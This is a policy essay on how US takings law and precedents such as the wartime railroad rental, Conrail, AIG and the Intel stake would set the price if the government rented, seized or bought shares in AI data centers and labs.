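General Motors had leased a warehouse in Chicago for twenty years and fitted it out to store car parts. In June 1942 the Army took about 93,000 square feet of it for roughly a year, and the company had less than two weeks to clear the space. The government's expert valued the floor space at 35 cents per square foot per year, and the company's experts valued it at 43 cents. The jury awarded $38,597.86, or about 40 cents per square foot. The trial judge refused to hear the company's evidence that moving its stock had cost over $46,000 and that it had lost over $31,000 in bins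 and other fixtures. General Motors also still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that if the government could pay the long-term rate for an empty building, it could take any property for short periods and leave the owner with a loss many times larger than the payment. The right measure was the rent that a long-term tenant would charge a temporary occupant. Long-term rents could be evidence of that price, but they did not determine it. The cost of moving out was also evidence, since any tenant would consider it before agreeing to leave for a year. The government had to pay separately for fixtures it destroyed or damaged, but not for lost goodwill or harm to the company's business. *Kimball Laundry* later allowed more compensation for such losses.

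This reasoning favors the owner of a data center. A government that suddenly took one gigawatt for a year would want to pay $12 billion, the rate for customers with long contracts. The owner would answer that the relevant market under *General Motors* is temporary customers who need a gigawatt immediately, and that they pay $30 billion to $50 billion. The owner could not also claim the whole cost of moving its existing customers, because the justices admitted such costs only to show what the rent would be, and the short-notice rate may already reflect them.

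In reply, the government could cite the tugboat case, *Cors*, to exclude any part of the price that its own emergency demand created, although most of the present shortage comes from private labs. It could also argue that the few short-notice deals on record involve much less capacity and are weak evidence of the price of a whole gigawatt. A judge might settle on a figure between the two rates. For a three-year taking, long-term contracts would be better evidence, and the rent should be closer to $12 billion a year.

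The rule on fixtures could matter if the Army removed the existing servers to install its own. In the example above, that would add up to $24 billion. In a footnote, the Court observed that if the government had taken the warehouse with an option to renew each year, it would also have to pay for the option. The same footnote left open whether the government can condemn services such as heat and light. A data center can't run without electricity and cooling, so an owner might raise that question again.

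The length of the taking also affects whether compensation covers moving costs. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider these costs for tenants whose leases would end before the government left, because they would have had to move out anyway. In a 1950 case about Westinghouse, the Court confirmed the distinction between these tenants and those whose leases outlast the taking. If the Army took a lab's space for one year of a five-year lease, compensation would cover the cost of moving out and back, but it would not cover moving costs if the Army took all five years.

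### Who bears the losses

The government may prefer to have the owner's staff keep running the data centers under its orders. It did this with most of the country's coal mines in May 1943, when it seized them to prevent a strike and required their managers to agree to act as its agents. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 during the five months of federal control and sued for all of it. The Court of Claims awarded $2,241.26, mostly for the cost of higher payments to miners that a wartime board had recommended.

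The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) without agreeing on a reason. Four justices thought that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor, so it keeps the profits and bears the losses, even if the company would have lost more on its own. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote but would have charged the government only for losses that its own decisions had caused, because otherwise taxpayers would have to rescue any failing railroad or mine that the country needed in an emergency. The other four justices would have awarded nothing, since the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off.

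The difference could be large for a lab. Suppose a lab would have lost $2 billion in a year, but officials take control and stop its civilian sales, and it loses $10 billion instead. Four justices in *Pewee* would have charged the government $10 billion, and Reed would have charged it only the $8 billion increase. The dissenters might also have allowed $8 billion, but only if the owners proved how the year would otherwise have gone. Reed's rule is the safer prediction of what a court would award because the award in *Pewee* needed his vote.

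At a data center full of paying customers, a dispute is more likely to be about profits. If officials kept those customers, the government would, under the four justices' principle, receive the customers' payments and owe the owner rent for the use of the business. The two sums might largely cancel out. If officials removed the customers to make room for military work, the government would still owe the rent but collect no payments from customers.

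### Emergency powers over communications

Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, part of the Communications Act of 1934, is one of the few statutes that already set out how to pay for temporary government control. The president determines just compensation and certifies the amount to Congress, which must appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives only 75% of it and can sue for more.

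Suppose the president certifies $12 billion for a year's use of a gigawatt and the owner thinks it is worth $30 billion. The owner would collect $9 billion and sue. The government would then owe another $21 billion if the court agreed with the owner, or $3 billion if it agreed with the president. Under section 606, unlike the 1931 deposit procedure, the government holds back a quarter of its own estimate. This puts some pressure on an owner short of cash to accept the estimate, but it does not lower the compensation the Constitution requires.

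The section probably does not cover most of what is inside a data center. One part, which the president can use in any national emergency, covers radio stations and certain transmitting devices that could serve as navigational aids. Another covers any "facility or station for wire communication," but only during a war or threat of war and for up to six months afterward. Congress added wire facilities in 1942, and its report *Powers of President* calls them "wire communications systems," which at the time meant telephone and telegraph networks.

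The government could argue that a modern data center is a facility for wire communication, because the Act's definition of that term includes equipment incidental to sending signals by wire or cable. The definition fits the fiber lines and routers that connect a data center to its customers, but it fits poorly with chips used mainly for calculation. An order to take control of AI servers under section 606 would therefore face a serious legal challenge, and even if courts upheld it, the government would gain use of the servers without owning them.

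### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act gives officials a stronger position as customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the Act. Under the first, the president can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. Under the second, broader power, the president can require companies to accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have hardly tested this second power.

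A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers but doesn't give it a discount. Under the regulations that Rozenshtein discusses, a company can refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A hyperscaler that normally rents a gigawatt for $12 billion to $14 billion a year would have trouble demanding $40 billion, but a provider that specializes in short-notice capacity could reasonably say that $40 billion is its regular price.

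Rozenshtein's main question is whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. By default, a company can reject an order for something it does not supply. Hyperscalers already rent out servers, so an order for computing time has a stronger legal basis than the Pentagon's threatened order for Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. An order to build a new classified data center would be more doubtful. Officials might not need to issue an order, since Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior.

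The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government take a data center. Title II of the original 1950 Act allowed the president to requisition equipment, materials and facilities needed for defense in return for just compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and has not restored it. The Act's remaining powers are also temporary. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the latest extension ran only through September 2026, so later orders depend on another renewal.

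Orders that restrict an owner without giving the government anything to use may cost it nothing. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the owners' claims for compensation because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. An order to switch off AI servers during an emergency would be more like the closure of the gold mines than the government's operation of the coal mines.

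### Lenders, landlords and labs

An AI data center can have half a dozen owners and creditors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the financing of one group of sites for Anthropic. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centers' buildings. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and Google has made similar promises about Fluidstack's rent.

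In a permanent taking, secured lenders would be paid from the award before the owner. Suppose the chip company had borrowed the full $34.5 billion and a court valued the chips at $30 billion. The award would be just enough to repay the $30 billion of senior debt, and the holders of the $4.5 billion of junior debt would receive nothing unless Anthropic's lease required it to cover the shortfall.

The lab's own claim depends on what kind of contract it holds. A lease is property, and under *Petty Motor*, a tenant receives the market value of the remaining lease minus the agreed rent. If a lab pays $12 billion a year for a gigawatt that would now rent for $30 billion, and the government takes the whole remaining term, the lab could claim $18 billion for each year and the landlord the other $12 billion. The total is the same as if one company had owned everything. *Petty Motor* also denied any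 payment to a tenant whose lease provided that it would end on condemnation, so a lab with such a clause could receive nothing for its lease.

Many labs only have a contract to buy computing from a cloud provider. The leading case on such contracts is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. Before any deliveries, the government requisitioned the steel company's entire production for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. The Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which it had only frustrated.

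A lab whose provider had to serve the Pentagon first would be in much the same position as Omnia. It could not easily recover from the provider either, since the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for breaking contracts to comply with it. If the government seized the provider's machines, the provider could claim the market rent of $30 billion. The government would reply that the provider had already sold the year's computing for $12 billion and had lost only that amount. If a court agreed, the government would not have to pay the remaining $18 billion, and the lab would bear that loss.

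*International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) gives labs a better argument. A paper mill at Niagara Falls leased the right to draw water from a power company's canal. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the power the company could produce, so the company cut off the mill's water and the mill shut for most of 1918. The government argued that it had dealt only with the power company. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's water, which was property in its own right. A lab with exclusive use of identified servers is more like the mill, while one that buys computing by the hour is closer to Omnia. Anthropic's five-year lease of particular chips is probably closer to the mill's lease.

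Even a contract that counts as property may bring little compensation. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Since SpaceX could have withdrawn the capacity, a court would probably compensate Anthropic for little more than the notice period. Anthropic could cite *Almota* to argue that compensation should reflect the likelihood of renewal, but the tenant in that case had constructed its own buildings on the land.

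### What the government would still lack

A leading lab can earn more than $100 billion a year on a gigawatt of data center capacity, and the gap between that and the rent comes mostly from the lab's models. A government that leased the servers would have to run freely available models, train its own, or license one. Training would require researchers, and the power to condemn a building does not let the government force people to work there. The hyperscaler's technicians could resign too, although an ordinary lease would leave them in their jobs and make the owner responsible for keeping the machines running.

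A lease also covers only the machines that exist when it begins. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for computing equipment, energy and other supplies, plus $152 billion in obligations that included leases yet to start. Fitzgerald expects Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend about $1 trillion combined in 2027. A government that leased one gigawatt for three years would have no claim on that new capacity, and by the third year it would be running chips at least one generation behind those in the labs' newest data centers.

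## What owners received in past US takeovers

The railroad industry, which the federal government ran for 26 months during and after the First World War, is probably the largest business it has ever rented. Since then the government has bought a power company, taken over bankrupt railroads, and rescued an insurer, two mortgage companies and a carmaker. Most of the prices were negotiated, so they reflect what owners accepted or could not refuse, which may differ from what a court would have awarded.

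### Renting the railroads

By early November 1917, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports, according to Financial History (2024), and the railroad companies' voluntary efforts to clear them had failed. On December 26, President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads under a 1916 law.

Three months later, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each company a yearly rent of up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the railroads earned above the rent and covered the shortfall if they earned less. It also had to return the track and equipment in about the same condition as when it took them. The Northern Pacific's rent was $30.13 million a year, as Judge Williams recorded in a later lawsuit.

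This formula avoided most arguments about value. The federal railroad regulator already had the companies' accounts, and its certificate of the average was final for any company that signed an agreement. A company that refused to sign could collect up to 90% of the estimated rent and argue for the rest, first before three referees and then in the Court of Claims. Either side paid 6% interest on any money it turned out to owe.

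The law let the president agree to a different sum with a company whose recent earnings were plainly an unfair measure. Its examples included a railroad in receivership and one that had spent heavily on improvements that had not yet raised its income. Some owners asked for more, and *Railway earnings in 1919* left their pending claims out of its statistics.

The rents came to roughly $900 million a year for the whole industry, but the railroads did not earn that much under federal management. The large ones had net earnings of $516 million in 1919, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921). The Treasury covered the difference. Expenses exceeded receipts by $1.12 billion over the 26 months, according to the final estimate that the Director General of Railroads gave President Coolidge, which *Time* later reported. Guaranteeing the companies' earnings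 for another six months after their return in 1920 cost $536 million more, for a total of about $1.66 billion. The owners also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance.

Financial History puts the total payment to the companies at just over $1 billion. That is little more than one year's rent, so it seems more likely to be the deficit than the whole sum the owners received.

The railroads' owners did well under this arrangement. They collected a rent based on peacetime and early wartime profits while the government absorbed the rising costs. The public had the use of the network during the war, but the owners then got their property back and the public kept no stake in it. A government that rented a frontier lab on similar terms would take on a similar risk of rising costs.

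### Buying a power company

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933, built dams and sold their electricity at very low rates. Private utilities in the region cut their own rates by an average of 30%, according to Financial History (2022). They sued, but in January 1939 the Supreme Court held that they had no right to protection from the agency's competition.

Wendell Willkie ran Commonwealth & Southern, which owned the Tennessee Electric Power Company. Before the ruling, he had asked the TVA to pay $90 million for the subsidiary, and David Lilienthal, one of the agency's directors, had offered $57 million. A month after the ruling, they agreed on $78.4 million. That August, the TVA paid $44.7 million, and more than thirty local governments and cooperatives paid the rest.

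No court or independent appraiser set this price. Willkie had wanted a neutral party to set it, but by his account in Time's *Brutal Doctrine*, Lilienthal vetoed a plan for each side to name an arbitrator and the Supreme Court to nominate a third.

How much investors received depended on which securities they held. Time's *Appomattox Court House* reported that holders of the company's bonds and preferred stock received full face value, which left about $8 million for Commonwealth & Southern, the owner of nearly all the common stock. At Lilienthal's original price of $57 million, the bondholders and preferred stockholders would have been about $13 million short, and the common stock would have received nothing.

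Willkie complained in newspaper advertisements that Tennessee was buying the company for about four-fifths of its real value. If he was right, the company was worth about $98 million and its common stock about $28 million. Willkie's own company would then have lost roughly 70% of the value of its investment, even though the buyers paid 80% of what the business was worth. Common shareholders are paid last, so even a modest discount on a company with large fixed obligations can cost them most of their investment.

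Time magazine still considered the price pretty good, because subsidized competition threatened to slowly ruin the company. The government itself had created that competition. A federal AI lab that gave its models away could reduce the value of private labs in the same way.

The purchased assets stayed in public ownership. The TVA's power revenue rose from about $5.4 million in the year to June 1939 to $15.1 million the following year, although new dams and other purchases contributed.

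### Paying for bankrupt railroads

Penn Central, the railroad that later lost the Grand Central landmark case, filed for bankruptcy in June 1970. By 1973 several other railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt too, and Congress decided to combine their useful lines in a new company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail. The old companies would receive mostly Conrail stock, whose value nobody knew.

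Their creditors and shareholders objected that the Constitution entitled them to cash. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let the plan go ahead because the owners could sue in the Court of Claims for cash, with interest from the date of the taking, if the stock and other securities turned out to be worth less than the constitutional minimum. The Court declined to choose a valuation method, since nobody yet knew which lines Conrail would receive.

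In 1976 Congress guaranteed each railroad certificates worth the "net liquidation value" of its property, roughly what it would sell for, minus selling costs. The certificates paid 8% interest, and the government would subtract the value of the Conrail stock. Conrail took over the property on April 1, 1976, and the two sides spent more than four years arguing about the price.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a confidential briefing for President Carter, reports that the government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while the company demanded about $12 billion. The government's lawyers privately thought a court was more likely to award over $1.5 billion than less. They also thought Penn Central would refuse anything below about $1.36 billion, because it needed that much to redeem all the securities issued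 in its 1978 reorganization, so the price depended partly on the company's debts as well as on the value of its track.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement*, the government announced a settlement that valued Penn Central's property at $1.46 billion, or about $2.1 billion with interest. The $1.46 billion was nearly three times the government's first figure but only 12% of the company's demand. The government's lawyers expected that without a settlement, a court decision would take until the mid-1980s, and the litigation was costing the government about $20 million a year.

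Paying in certificates instead of cash had created another problem. The officials calculated that by 1980 the certificates would have sold for well below face value, because they carried 8% interest and were not due for redemption until 1987. Penn Central might therefore have received less than the Constitution required, even if the promised principal was the right amount for 1976. The government chose to redeem the certificates at once. Congress would face the same objection if it paid for an AI lab with long-term bonds that were worth less than their face value.

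The federal government paid $2.78 billion in settlements with all the bankrupt railroads, out of $7.44 billion in total federal spending on Conrail, according to *Economic Viability of Conrail* (Dayton, 1986), a Congressional Budget Office study. Much of the rest went to rebuilding track or covering losses. Conrail became profitable in the early 1980s. Thompson (1985) attributes this to several changes, including looser federal regulation, the end of Conrail's commuter services and a workforce cut from about 100,000 to about 40,000.

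Dayton estimated that the government's common stock was worth about $2.8 billion, but could be worth from $1.2 billion to $4.9 billion depending on Conrail's future profits and how investors valued them. The range was fourfold even though the railroad had ten years of accounts and fairly steady traffic. The government sold its 85% of the company to the public in March 1987 for $1.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987). Counting Conrail's cash, the government received $1.875 billion, according to *1987 Conrail IPO*, an account by Goldman Sachs, which managed the sale. Taxpayers recovered about a quarter of what they had spent, before inflation. The stock that the railroads' former owners had given up in the settlement gave them no claim on the recovery.

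### Rescuing AIG

American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, ran out of cash in September 2008. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion at a high interest rate and demanded 79.9% of its equity in return. The board accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy. Federal commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

AIG's existing shareholders kept their shares, but these now represented about a fifth of the company. Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011 for at least $25 billion. In 2015, in *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the equity. But he awarded nothing, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and the shareholders would probably have lost everything,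 so the government had not left them worse off.

In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling on the Federal Reserve's authority, holding that any claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The government sold its last AIG shares in 2012. The Treasury calculated that it and the Federal Reserve recovered about $22.7 billion more than they had committed.

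If a frontier lab could not pay for its computing contracts and the government lent it money in exchange for most of its stock, shareholders seeking compensation would have to show that they would have kept something of value without the loan. If private investors had offered a rescue on better terms, a court could measure the loss by comparing the two offers. If no one else would lend, the compensation might be zero, as it was for Starr. If the government imposed such terms on a lab that could easily raise money elsewhere, it could not successfully argue that the owners had lost nothing.

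### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The same month, the federal housing regulator took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans. It used a conservatorship, which lets a regulator run a troubled company without buying it. The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses and received preferred stock with a 10% dividend, along with warrants to buy 79.9% of their common stock for almost nothing. Private shareholders kept their shares but lost control, and their dividends stopped.

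The Treasury put in about $191 billion. In 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, it replaced the 10% dividend with a claim on nearly all their net worth above a small reserve. By 2019 it had collected about $300 billion in dividends. A simple profit figure is misleading because these dividends did not reduce what the companies would have to pay to retire the preferred stock. The Treasury had received more cash than it put in and still held a very large claim.

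Shareholders argued that the 2012 change had taken their property, but most of their claims failed. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its statutory powers. A federal appeals court rejected the takings claims in 2022, partly because the companies had lost the right to keep the government out once the conservatorship began. But in 2023 a jury awarded one group of shareholders $612 million, finding that the change had violated an implied promise of fair dealing in their share contracts. The jury based the award on the fall in share prices when the Treasury announced the change. The companies were liable for the award, so the Treasury did not have to pay.

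The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have now lasted 18 years. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would probably address the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman urged the government to end the conservatorships by the end of 2027 (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). But by mid-November the push for privatization had collapsed (Pascus, 2026, *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart*).

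The division of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's value between taxpayers and private shareholders is still undecided. At the end of 2024, the Treasury's preferred stock entitled it to about $340 billion in a liquidation before other shareholders received anything. If the Treasury insists on that claim, the common stock may be worth little. If it treats past dividends as repayment, the common stock could be worth far more, although the Treasury could still take most of it through its warrants, which expire in September 2028. Sinnock (2026), in *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook*, reported in July that the investor Michael Burry was watching both the preferred claim and a 2028 deadline.

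Congress had chartered Fannie and Freddie, and a statute already gave their regulator the power to take them over, but no comparable statute covers AI labs. If Congress passed one now, existing shareholders could fairly argue they had not bought their stock subject to that power. Investors who bought afterwards would have a weaker case.

### General Motors

General Motors went through an ordinary bankruptcy court, but the government provided the money. The Treasury invested about $49.5 billion, starting with emergency loans in December 2008. GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and less than six weeks later a new company bought its better factories and brands. The Treasury received about 61% of the new company's common stock. A health care trust for retired autoworkers received 17.5%, the Canadian and Ontario governments 11.7%, and the old company's bondholders and other unsecured creditors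 10%, plus warrants to buy more.

General Motors' old shareholders received nothing because the company could not pay its creditors in full. By the time the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, it had recovered about $39 billion and lost roughly $10.5 billion. Most of the public money had gone to keep the business operating and to protect workers, suppliers and some creditors.

Dealers who lost their franchises in the restructurings of General Motors and Chrysler brought a takings claim. In *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), a federal appeals court required them to show that the franchises would have had value if the government had not rescued the companies. The reasoning in the AIG case was similar. An owner cannot use the price of a business that survives on public money to show what it would have been worth without that money.

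### The amounts compared

The table uses approximate conversions based on consumer prices and compares each amount with GDP in a year close to when most of the money was spent. The last line gives Anthropic's value on December 4, 2026, using both share counts.

| Case | What the amount covers | At the time | In 2026 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1918–1920 | Rent to owners, per year | $0.9 billion | $20 billion | 1.2% |
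| Railroads, 1918–1920 | Federal loss, including the six-month guarantee | $1.66 billion | $32 billion | 2.1% |
| Tennessee Electric Power, 1939 | Purchase price | $78.4 million | $1.9 billion | 0.08% |
| Conrail's predecessors, 1981–1985 | Settlements with bankrupt railroads | $2.78 billion | $10 billion | 0.09% |
| AIG, from 2008 | Largest federal commitment | $182 billion | $280 billion | 1.2% |
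| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | Treasury investment | $191 billion | $290 billion | 1.3% |
| General Motors, 2008–2009 | Treasury investment | $49.5 billion | $77 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Market value | $1.23–1.67 trillion | $1.23–1.67 trillion | 4–5% |

Anthropic's issued shares are worth more than all the other amounts in the table combined, even after adjusting for inflation. In the three rescues, the money went into the companies as loans, investments or guarantees, while a purchase of Anthropic would pay its shareholders and leave no new money in the business.

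The railroads were a much larger part of the economy in 1918 than any AI lab is now. At a 5% return, a rent of $900 million a year implies property worth about $18 billion, or nearly a quarter of that year's GDP. The government kept the annual cost to a little over 1% of GDP by renting the companies instead of buying them. The same share of today's GDP would be almost $400 billion a year, enough to pay an annual return of at least 20% on Anthropic's entire market value.

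### How far the pattern holds

Owners generally received the least when their companies were failing. Penn Central's owners were paid the liquidation value of its property, and General Motors shareholders received nothing. Shareholders of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept stock whose value depended heavily on federal support. In most of these cases, the government took over a business that had already lost most of its value, rather than negotiating a bargain price for a healthy one, and the public paid heavily to keep it running.

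Regulation and public competition also held down takeover prices. Federal regulators controlled the railroads' rates, so past profits were a reasonable guide to what the companies could have earned. The TVA's cheap electricity limited what a private utility could charge, which made $78.4 million more attractive to Willkie than it would have been a few years earlier.

There is less evidence that the government pays close to market value for healthy companies. The railroads received rent, which is little evidence of what a court would have awarded for permanent ownership. Tennessee Electric Power was solvent and received a price between the two sides' opening figures, but its parent held almost all the common stock, so there was no active market price to compare it with. None of these cases involved a permanent, compulsory purchase of a large, profitable company whose shares traded freely.

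The average payment to owners also depends on which takeovers are included. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States* surveys takeovers from 1917 to 2009, and an article based on it, republished by Bunk, counts hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War alone. Many wartime seizures, like those of the coal mines, were temporary. A government also has more reason to take over a company when the company is about to collapse or when a war or strike interrupts its work. Famous cases therefore include many owners with little bargaining power, and averaging their payments would underestimate the cost of taking over a company with plenty of cash and willing investors.

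Comparing payments with what owners demanded is no more helpful. Willkie received 87% of his asking price, Penn Central about 12% of its demand before interest, and Starr nothing. Applied to a claim of $1.67 trillion for Anthropic, those percentages would give $1.45 trillion, $200 billion and zero. They differ because of the condition of each business, the law that applied and how much each owner exaggerated, so none of them can be used to discount a claim by a lab's owners.

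The railroad formula fails for a different reason, which is that it bases rent on past income. Suppose a lab lost $4 billion three years ago, lost $1 billion the year after and earned $2 billion last year, and now expects to earn $20 billion. Its three-year average is a loss of $1 billion, so the ordinary rule from 1918 would set its rent at zero, even if investors valued it at $1 trillion. The lab could make a strong case under the exception for companies whose recent spending had not yet raised their income, but the exception contains no formula. The president and the lab would have to agree on a figure. If they could not, the referees and then the Court of Claims would have to estimate the lab's future profits or use its share price.

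## Government equity stakes acquired by agreement

Since 2025 the federal government has become a part-owner of many companies without using eminent domain against any of them. It had made about 30 deals when the Council on Foreign Relations published *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. An early tally in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put federal commitments at $10 billion, most of it for the chipmaker Intel. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than four times that amount.

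### Turning Intel's grants into shares

On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government had agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded to the company. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. Intel described the stake as 9.9%, which is the number of new shares as a percentage of the shares outstanding in June. After they were issued, the new shares made up about 9% of the company.

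The real price depends on what would otherwise have happened to the grants. Trump said days later that he had paid nothing for stock worth about $11 billion. If the government would have paid the grants anyway, he was right. If it could lawfully have canceled them, Intel sold its shares at a discount of about 19%. The real price was probably somewhere between the two. According to a shareholder lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner 2026), by late June Intel had requested only $850 million that it had earned but not yet received, so much of the rest still depended on building factories on schedule. The deal largely released Intel from those conditions, and from profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already collected.

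The government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion when the company's shares peaked on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6 (Phillips, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, 2026). By late November it was worth close to $25 billion (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). Most of the gain came from the rise in Intel's shares rather than an unusually low purchase price. Nvidia bought Intel stock at $23.28 a share, and by November 6 its investment was worth 2.4 times what it had paid, compared with 2.75 times for the government's stake.

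### A veto at U.S. Steel and new money for MP Materials

The administration got a veto over some of U.S. Steel's decisions but no claim on its profits. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy the company for about $14.9 billion, and President Biden had blocked the sale on national security grounds. In June 2025 President Trump let the sale go ahead in return for a golden share. With it, the president can stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production or jobs abroad, closing certain plants early or cutting the investment that Nippon had promised. The government can also choose one director. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use the veto.

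The government paid nothing for its golden share in U.S. Steel, and the share has no market price. Nippon Steel bears the cost, since it may have to keep unprofitable plants open.

In July 2025 the Defense Department paid MP Materials, which mines rare earth metals in California, $400 million in new money for preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares. With warrants to buy more, the department's potential stake came to about 15% (S&P Global 2025). The department also guaranteed a minimum price for MP's main product for ten years and promised to find buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. MP's shares rose by about half on the day of the announcement. Valuing the company at about $2.7 billion by dividing $400 million by 15% would be misleading, because exercising the warrants costs extra and the price guarantee could cost the government far more than the stock did.

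The Energy Department also let Lithium Americas postpone $182 million in loan payments in exchange for warrants for 5% of the company, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*. The investment site Small Caps later valued that stake at about $93 million and reported that the MP stake had more than doubled. Both figures date from when Intel traded at about $38, so they are well out of date.

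| Company | What the government gave | What it received | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded | 433.3 million shares | About $25 billion, late November 2026 |
| U.S. Steel | Approval of its sale | Golden share, one director | No market price |
| MP Materials | $400 million, a price guarantee and purchase commitments | Stock and warrants for about 15% | More than doubled, early report |
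| Lithium Americas | Delay of $182 million in loan payments | Warrants for 5% | About $93 million, early report |

These prices cannot be scaled up to estimate the cost of buying a whole company. The Intel deal implies a price of about $90 billion for all of Intel's existing shares, but investors who accept some dilution to free up $8.9 billion in grants would not necessarily sell all their shares at the same price. In each case the company also wanted something only the government could provide.

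### The proposals for AI labs

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed that AI companies donate stock to a public wealth fund, which would pass the gains on to citizens. Altman had first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to all the companies. Five days later he said he would soon host 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss giving something back, as Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) recounts.

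The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that is about $42.6 billion (The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026)). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%, or $8.5 billion to $42.6 billion. OpenAI wanted other labs to contribute similar stakes. The Financial Times named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but none had commented publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Anthropic had supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", or investment accounts for the public, in a recent paper, but that is different from offering its own stock.

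A person familiar with the talks told Axios in July that they were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No lab appears to have publicly refused, and by early December there was no public sign of a final agreement.

The stakes would be worth a modest amount per person. OpenAI's 5% comes to about $125 for each American. If Anthropic also gave 5%, the two stakes would be worth $104 billion to $146 billion at the valuations given earlier, or roughly $300 to $430 per person. These figures are the total value of the stock, whereas the Sanders fund is meant to distribute about $1,000 per person every year.

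OpenAI's shareholders might still gain from donating 5% of the company. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has argued that 5% will look modest next to the Sanders plan. A levy of half the company would cost shareholders ten times as much, so the donation would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a levy by at least ten percentage points. Investors who spoke to Axios, however, thought it looked like a publicity stunt.

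OpenAI would also have to decide whose ownership to reduce. If it issued new shares, its nonprofit parent's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, costing the nonprofit about $11 billion. The nonprofit could reasonably ask whether a government fund would serve its mission better than the nonprofit could.

### What 5% or 10% of a lab buys

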